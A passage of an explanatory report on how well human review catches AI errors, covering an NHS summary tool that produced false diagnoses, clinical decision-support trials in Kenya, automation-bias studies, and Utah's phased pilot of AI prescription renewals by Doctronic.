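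Courts could run the simple check when someone uploads a document, and send back a list of citations that the software couldn't find. A warning would be safer than automatic rejection because some of the missing cases would be real. The check would save time for judges like Marina Garcia Marmolejo in Texas, who complained of having "scant resources to spare" for finding fake citations. It would also help people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries. They have no licence to lose and often can't afford a legal database. Dela Torre would have learned that her citation was wrong before anyone else read it.

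## Whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. At a routine blood test the next day, he and a nurse went through his records and found AI-written summaries. The false diagnosis came from a summary by Annie, a tool that Anima Health sells to doctors' practices for summarising incoming documents.

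According to *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), the summary left out the severe tonsillitis that had taken the man to hospital at around that time. It falsely reported chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed the wrong drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

Annie was registered as a low-risk medical device, and clinicians must review such tools' output before it enters a patient's record. Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), said a person reviews every document. In this case a member of staff spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error.

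The reviewer had noticed the problem, so this was not automation bias. The correction failed at the last step, which better software could have made safer, for instance by discarding the AI's draft once someone had edited it. Ordinary code could also have checked the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals. An NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable if an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries, and that many elderly patients might not notice them. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions. A single case can't show how often Annie makes mistakes or how often reviewers miss them.

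### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, reverses these roles. The clinician makes the decisions, and a tool called AI Consult checks them for mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. They treat patients of all ages for almost anything.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks the clinician's notes each time they finish a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model with a summary of the relevant guidelines, and the answer arrives in under three seconds on average. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.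 A red alert pops up over the record, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged.

In early tests, the red alerts appeared too often when parts of a patient's history were missing. Penda relaxed the rule to make them less frequent, because clinicians may start to ignore a tool that keeps interrupting them.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, in a study covering nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35%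 without it, and still found treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

The panel read notes without seeing patients, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the same care look better. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Penda also phoned patients eight days later, but only about 39% answered. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

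The tool helped much less at first. In the opening weeks, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see its alerts. Penda then coached its clinicians and told them how they ranked against each other, and the figure fell to about 20%. Diagnostic errors fell 6% in the first month, too little to distinguish from no effect, so much of the later benefit probably came from the managers' coaching and feedback.

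A green tick also doesn't reliably mean that the treatment is right. The panel found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green.

### Did patients get better?

Researchers mostly from outside Penda and OpenAI then ran a randomised trial of the tool, with patients' health as the main outcome (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

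Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

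The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 consultations, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. About 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, so better decisions may have had little effect on the main result. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

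Averages can also hide rare but serious cases, since one such case would barely change the failure rate among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. These clinicians accepted too little of the tool's advice, the opposite of automation bias. Unlike clinicians in the earlier study, they had no extra incentives to use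 the tool.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors would notice errors in an AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their randomised trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

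Doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

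The trial was small and the patients were fictitious. No group worked without AI, so the results do not show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. An AI error rate of 50% is also unrealistically high. It may have exaggerated the harm, but frequent errors also give doctors more reason to become suspicious.

An earlier experiment suggests that experience helps clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, but that even the most experienced miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced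 radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Many AI tools now cite sources so that users can check the tools' answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether this works. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the AI's choice with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether the passages supported that choice, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

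The citations helped less when the AI was wrong. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when a passage seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but the problem resembles that of a lawyer who confirms that a case exists without checking what it decided. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing that the drug is the correct treatment.

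Results for pathologists are mixed. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations, but the AI was wrong only 120 times, so there was little bad advice to follow. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analysed 560 estimates of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. The AI's advice led pathologists to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 right ones, so on this measure they would have done slightly better without it. Time pressure did not make them follow bad advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

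### Agreement over two years of practice

Experiments last a few hours, but a hospital may use the same AI for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

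The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard, and the falling rate fits both explanations. The death rate among patients did not change, although each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month. But some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, the first group was rejecting too many or the second too few.

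Later scans did not show who was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI disagreed, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment. Hospitals will often face this problem when they check whether their reviewers improve on the AI's results, because treatment can remove the evidence.

### Losing the skill to check

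Reviewers also need to stay good enough at the task to notice a mistake. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI helps doctors spot polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

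Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before their centres began using AI in late 2021, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) performed without AI afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

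This was an observational study of past records covering only a few months, and other changes at the centres that winter, such as in workload, could have contributed. It also does not show that the doctors permanently lost a skill. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out, and Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". Either explanation would make doctors worse at catching the AI's mistakes, since a doctor who waits for the AI to point out a polyp will tend to miss the ones it misses.

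The Kenyan clinicians seem to have learned from their AI instead. Over the 2025 study, the share of their visits in which the tool's first rating was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for colleagues who could not see the alerts. This may be because AI Consult comments after the clinician has made a decision, so the clinician still practises making it, whereas the colonoscopy AI helps while the doctor is still looking.

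### The argument that review makes care worse

All of this assumes that the doctor is the better judge. Zeke Emanuel and co-authors disputed that in their *JAMA* article, writing that having humans correct an AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). If the AI is right more often than the doctor, many of the doctor's corrections will replace right answers with wrong ones.

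The main evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Its most important comparison is between tasks that people did better than the AI and tasks that the AI did better. When people were better, the combination beat the people alone by about half a standard deviation, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about the same amount. On average, people with AI still did clearly better than people without it.

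Four trials have compared doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 alone scored far higher on written cases than doctors who could use it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system combining several language models against 23 doctors on rare diseases. The counts in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

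| Trial | What the figures measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Mean score for diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full success with a case | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

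AI alone performed best each time, though in the trial by Everett and colleagues its lead over doctors with AI could have been due to chance. That trial also shows that the gap can vary. It used the same cases and scoring as the trial by Goh and colleagues, and GPT-4 alone did about as well in both, but the doctors in the Everett trial gained much more from AI, using a tool that pointed out where they and the AI disagreed.

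When doctors gave the AI their own diagnoses before it answered, its supposedly independent list included all three of their initial suggestions in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A second opinion from an AI is therefore more useful if the AI has not seen the first one.

None of these trials used one of today's leading models, which have probably widened the gap. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with models including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on 150 primary care cases. On one measure, reviewers gave their top verdict to 55% of GPT-5.6-sol's plans but to fewer than a third of the doctors' plans. The study did not test doctors using the models. In October, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system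 was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, though Microsoft has an interest in that result.

John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected that some of the studies behind the *JAMA* article were only simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). He also cited research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. This is a serious problem for the article's argument, because a written case contains facts that somebody has already collected and thought worth recording. In Nairobi, Njeri had to put a stethoscope on the infant's chest before any clinician or AI could suspect a heart defect.

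However, the objection applies more to replacing doctors than to removing their review. A clinic could have a nurse collect the facts and let the AI decide on the treatment. According to Epocrates, the *JAMA* article also makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

### When review helps

Whether review improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, what share of its mistakes the reviewer corrects, and what share of its right answers the reviewer wrongly overturns. If these are *a*, *c* and *o*, then:

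accuracy after review = *a* × (1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Review helps only if the corrected mistakes, (1 − *a*) × *c*, outnumber the overturned right answers, *a* × *o*. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 of an AI's treatment decisions, corrects 60% of the mistakes and overturns 4% of the right answers. The table shows what happens as the AI improves and the doctor's two rates stay the same.

| Right before review | Mistakes corrected | Right answers overturned | Right after review |
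|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 60 | 36 | 924 |
| 950 | 30 | 38 | 942 |
| 980 | 12 | 39 | 953 |

The doctor's review makes the weakest AI's answers more accurate but the other two AIs' answers less accurate. When an AI is more accurate, the doctor has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overturn. For the doctor to improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects must be more than nine times the share of its right answers that the doctor overturns. For an AI that is right 98% of the time, it must be more than 49 times as large.

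Across 736 answers in the dermatology study, the AI was right 644 times and wrong 92 times. After seeing its advice, the doctors gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong (34%), but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). They finished with 608 right answers, 36 fewer than the AI alone. These doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they may have rejected good advice more often than a reviewer who starts from the AI's draft would. Such a reviewer would probably also miss more of the AI's mistakes.

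A clinic can have doctors review only the cases that the AI rates as least certain. Suppose that, for the AI that is right 980 times out of 1,000, the 100 least certain cases contain 15 of its 20 mistakes. If the same doctor reviews only those 100, they correct nine mistakes and overturn about three right answers, which brings the total to 986. This is better than the AI alone and much better than reviewing every case. But it works only if the AI's certainty ratings are a good guide to where it is wrong, and no doctor sees the other five mistakes.

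Counting answers also treats all mistakes as equal. The 12 mistakes that the doctor corrects in the last row of the table might include recommending a drug the patient is allergic to, while most of the 39 new mistakes might be choosing a slightly worse antibiotic. Review would then be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. The formula also leaves out that a doctor who signs off a treatment gives the patient someone to hold responsible.

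Hospitals could measure how often a reviewer catches the AI's mistakes and how often the reviewer accepts its correct advice, instead of assuming that review works. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compared primary care doctors' plans before and after they saw advice from Gemini 3 Flash, and separated harmful changes from useful additions. A hospital could plant known errors in a reviewer's normal work, as Garfield could. It would also need to include cases where the AI is known to be right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

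## Prescriptions renewed by AI in Utah

Since the start of 2026, people in Utah with certain long-term conditions have been able to pay $4 to have an AI renew a prescription. The service belongs to Doctronic, a New York start-up that also runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally. But a licensed doctor had to approve every renewal at first. The plan was to remove this check in stages as evidence of safety built up, so Utah has to decide how much evidence is enough.

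### One renewal from start to finish

A man in rural Utah might run out of refills for apixaban, a blood thinner he takes because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke, weeks before his doctor's next free appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out what would happen next.

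He creates a free account, and an outside company verifies his identity so that he can't collect the same drug through several accounts. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his. If it can't, it rejects his request and gives him an email address for technical support.

Next, Doctronic looks him up in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' records of prescriptions. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks what he takes apixaban for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, and any blood tests he was due to have.

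The AI compares the man's answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. Renewals are marked as coming from an AI and go to the pharmacy he chooses, where a pharmacist with doubts can refer them to a Doctronic doctor. He can also ask for a doctor at any point.

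The system checks his identity and last prescription against documents and pharmacy records, so he would find it hard to get those wrong. The check on whether he should still be taking the drug depends mostly on what he tells the chatbot. Suppose he has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen makes dangerous bleeding more likely in someone on apixaban. He bought it in a supermarket, so the pharmacy records don't show it, and he may not think it worth mentioning.

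### What the sandbox sets aside

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise a prescription renewal. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it run a regulatory sandbox for AI products. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The office argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that most of the state's rules are older than the technology and can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. A pilot is supposed to produce evidence about whether the legislature should change the rule.

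In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also exempted the service from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and patients can still sue. Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

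According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania objected that the state should have asked for data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's application relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. A sandbox exists partly to collect data that a company could not otherwise lawfully collect, but Doctronic would not have needed a waiver to run its AI on old renewal requests and compare its answers with doctors' decisions.

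### The list of drugs

The agreement allowed the AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin D and hay fever tablets to statins, inhalers, contraceptive pills, antidepressants and blood thinners. The company left out injectable drugs and controlled substances. Most of the list is low-risk, according to Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

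The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone he worried about the blood thinners that remain, because a patient may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

### Which phase has the pilot reached?

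Doctronic has to pass through three phases, and doctors check less in each one:

| Phase | What a doctor checks | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The first 250 in each group of drugs |
| 2 | Every renewal, soon after it has gone to the pharmacy | The next 1,000 |
| 3 | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, and any case that the AI, the patient or the pharmacist escalates | Until the pilot ends |

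In phase 1, doctors review renewals before they are issued. Phases 2 and 3 are unsupervised deployment, since most patients would have their tablets before a doctor looked at the case, if one ever did. Phase 3 still includes some later review, so the AI would not work entirely without checks. The signed agreement requires doctors to review every case in phase 2, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker version in which the company samples only 10%.

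The agreement originally ended phase 1 after 250 patients in total. The office later changed this to 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs, and it must also approve each move to phase 2. This was a substantial improvement, because 250 patients spread across the drug list's nine classes would have averaged only about 28 per class, with perhaps a handful on blood thinners.

In July, Doctronic told Perrone that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase 1. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI had completed fewer than 600 requests by the end of September, based on data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published. If a completed request roughly equals a filled prescription, and the groups are the nine classes on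 the list, at most two groups could have reached 250 by then. Doctors had therefore probably approved nearly all of the AI's renewals in advance.

At that pace, the slower groups may never leave phase 1. Nine groups need a total of 2,250 filled prescriptions. At fewer than 600 every nine months, that would take almost three years even if the prescriptions were spread equally across the groups. The pilot can run for three years at most, and only if the state grants two extensions. Its first year ended in October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

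### What 97% agreement means

The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new blood tests, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. Fierce Healthcare gives their verdicts as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

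| The AI's decision | The doctors' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | The doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | The doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors. A renewal counted as correct if either of two doctors approved it. The first doctor approved 91%, and the second reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. The second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 renewals the first approved, but did not review them.

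The method is lenient, but the figure is still informative. If each doctor had objected to 9% of renewals at random, both would have objected to the same renewal less than 1% of the time (0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.008), and "agreement" would have been 99%. Both actually objected to about 3%, so the second doctor also objected to roughly a third of the renewals the first had objected to. These cases probably deserve the most attention.

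The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the man on apixaban didn't mention his ibuprofen, both doctors would see no problem in the file and approve the renewal. Agreement therefore measures whether the AI reaches the same decision as a doctor who has read the same file, not whether the file was complete. The doctors work for the company and probably know what the AI recommended, so automation bias could also have raised the score.

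The state began its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor, according to Nonalgorithmic. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, has said Doctronic's main fault so far is excessive caution, since it often refers uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The 87 cases in the table support this, but there were more than twice as many (193) in which the doctor thought escalation was right.

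### The figures to September

Between January and September, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests. Fewer than 600 of these, about a quarter at most, count as completed by the AI. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they may be percentages of different totals. If a person asks for a drug that isn't on the list, sends a blurred photograph or gives up halfway through the questions, that is still a request, but the AI may never have reached a decision about it.

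Nonalgorithmic does not define "completed". The word probably means the AI took the request through to a renewal, including the doctor's approval in phase 1. If so, roughly three out of four requests ended another way, such as in an escalation or an abandoned form. This matters for the claim that the service saves doctors work. It does not make the service less safe, and a system that often stops may well be safer than one that rarely does.

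Doctors flagged safety concerns in 13 of the reviewed renewals, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI in each case. If they reviewed all of the completed requests, that is at least 2%, which is consistent with the 3% from the first five months. These cases are also a reason for caution in the next phase. A doctor can stop such a renewal in phase 1 before the patient gets the drug, but the monthly sample of 5–10% in phase 3 would include only about one of the 13, and a doctor would see it after the patient had the drug.

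Doctronic also reports no adverse events. This is reassuring about the AI and a doctor together, which is what patients have received, but it is little evidence about the AI alone. The company can also report only the events it hears about. If the man on apixaban went to hospital with a bleeding ulcer, the staff would treat him and have no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

### How much 250 clean cases can prove

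Even if doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the AI could still do considerable harm. If it made serious errors 1.2% of the time, the chance of finding none in 250 renewals would be 0.988^250, or about 5%. By convention, an error rate is considered implausible if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. So this result would make rates above 1.2% implausible, but it would be compatible with any lower rate.

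Dividing 3 by the number of cases is a quicker way to get the same answer. This works because the chance of no errors in *n* cases, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is close to e^(−*np*) when the error rate *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

| Reviewed renewals, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | About 10% | About 10,000 |
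| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row shows the average number per class under the original agreement, the second shows phase 1 for one group of drugs, and the third shows phases 1 and 2 together. The true rate could be far lower than these limits, or zero. But if a blood thinner is going to tens of thousands of people, the state would want to exclude a rate of one in 400, and 1,250 cases are barely enough to do that.

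A group can also pass because most of its prescriptions are for its safest drug. The class that contains apixaban has five drugs, including aspirin. If 200 of the 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, finding no serious errors in the other 50 would still be compatible with a serious error rate of about 6% for the riskier drugs.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 clean cases doubles to 2.4%. It also assumes that the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the AI has been too cautious and that the company can tune it to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but the AI could then miss some of the 193 justified escalations per 1,000. The clean cases from before the change would also no longer reflect the system in use. The state could require a new count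 after any change to the escalation rules.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

The pilot began in December, before the state announced it, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of it only afterwards. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill needs a clinical decision about dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without this decision, patients could stay on an outdated treatment "for months or years".

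The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its letters should result from public meetings.

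The state's answer was good for phase 1, because a suspension in April would have stopped a service in which doctors approved each prescription. But the board had objected to the whole plan, under which doctors would stop giving that approval. The American College of Physicians stated the objection more precisely in June. It acknowledged the review in phase 1 but was concerned about the goal of letting renewals proceed without a doctor's prior approval.

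The board was also right that the state had consulted it too late. Perrone reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. Officials have since set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals before the state approves them. The pilot's supporters point out that the board has an interest in protecting doctors' work, but the state turned out to share the board's concern about blood thinners.

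### Facts the software does not have

The most detailed criticism appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and two colleagues noted that nothing in the public documents shows that Doctronic can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The list of drugs includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Doctors need blood tests to prescribe either safely.

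The kidneys of the man on apixaban, for example, help clear the drug, so if they begin to fail, the usual dose may become too strong. A blood test would reveal the problem long before he felt ill. The chatbot can ask whether he has had the test, but he might truthfully answer yes without knowing that the result was bad. His own doctor could look up the result.

An older study shows how much accuracy can fall when patients supply the facts. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some could consult one of three chatbots from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer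 than 35%, no better than the people without them. Users often left out important details and sometimes missed a correct suggestion in the chatbot's answer.

Those models are now well out of date, and a current one would ask better follow-up questions. Doctronic's task is also much easier, because the patient already has a diagnosis and a drug, the chatbot works through a set of questions, and nobody has to interpret its advice. But the study separates how well a model reasons from complete facts from how well it does with the facts that people give it, a difference that a single accuracy figure can hide. Doctronic's 97% mostly measures the first. The state could measure the second by comparing a sample of patients' answers with their medical records.

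### How carefully do doctors check?

The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether to make Doctronic obtain each patient's health record. It points out that in many clinics, a doctor who may never have met the patient works through a queue of refill requests with only a limited look at recent tests. Telehealth companies have renewed prescriptions for years without patients' earlier records. Utah also lets pharmacists give emergency refills, usually for 30 days, without asking a doctor.

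If this is right, the board was comparing Doctronic with an ideal standard of care that many patients never receive. However, the memorandum acknowledges that national data on how closely doctors review each renewal are limited, so nobody yet knows whether the AI reviews renewals as carefully as the average clinic does. The state could find out by mixing a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics with the AI's and having its volunteers review them all in the same way, without telling them which ones came from the AI.

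The office also acknowledged that its comparisons have limits. A pharmacist giving an emergency refill may know the customer and can see and talk to them, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. A patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

Going without medicine also does harm. If the man runs out of apixaban while waiting for an appointment, his risk of stroke goes up. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. A strict requirement for health records could exclude many of them.

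That last number covers everyone who stops taking a drug for any reason, including side effects, cost and forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes being unable to afford the medicine. Gerke and colleagues asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem, according to gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside security test had also found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office thought harm to typical users unlikely.

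In the end, the office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their health record or have a free video visit, and would record the reason if they refused both. It justified this partly on the grounds that the drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the memorandum, where the office wanted current laboratory results on file before Doctronic released some of the listed drugs.

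### Stricter rules for the riskiest drugs

For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office demanded that the AI ask before each refill about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and other signs of bleeding, as well as recent painkiller use and planned operations. If the patient answers "yes" to any question, the AI should refer the case to a doctor. The first refill should last only 30 days, and the patient should see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that.

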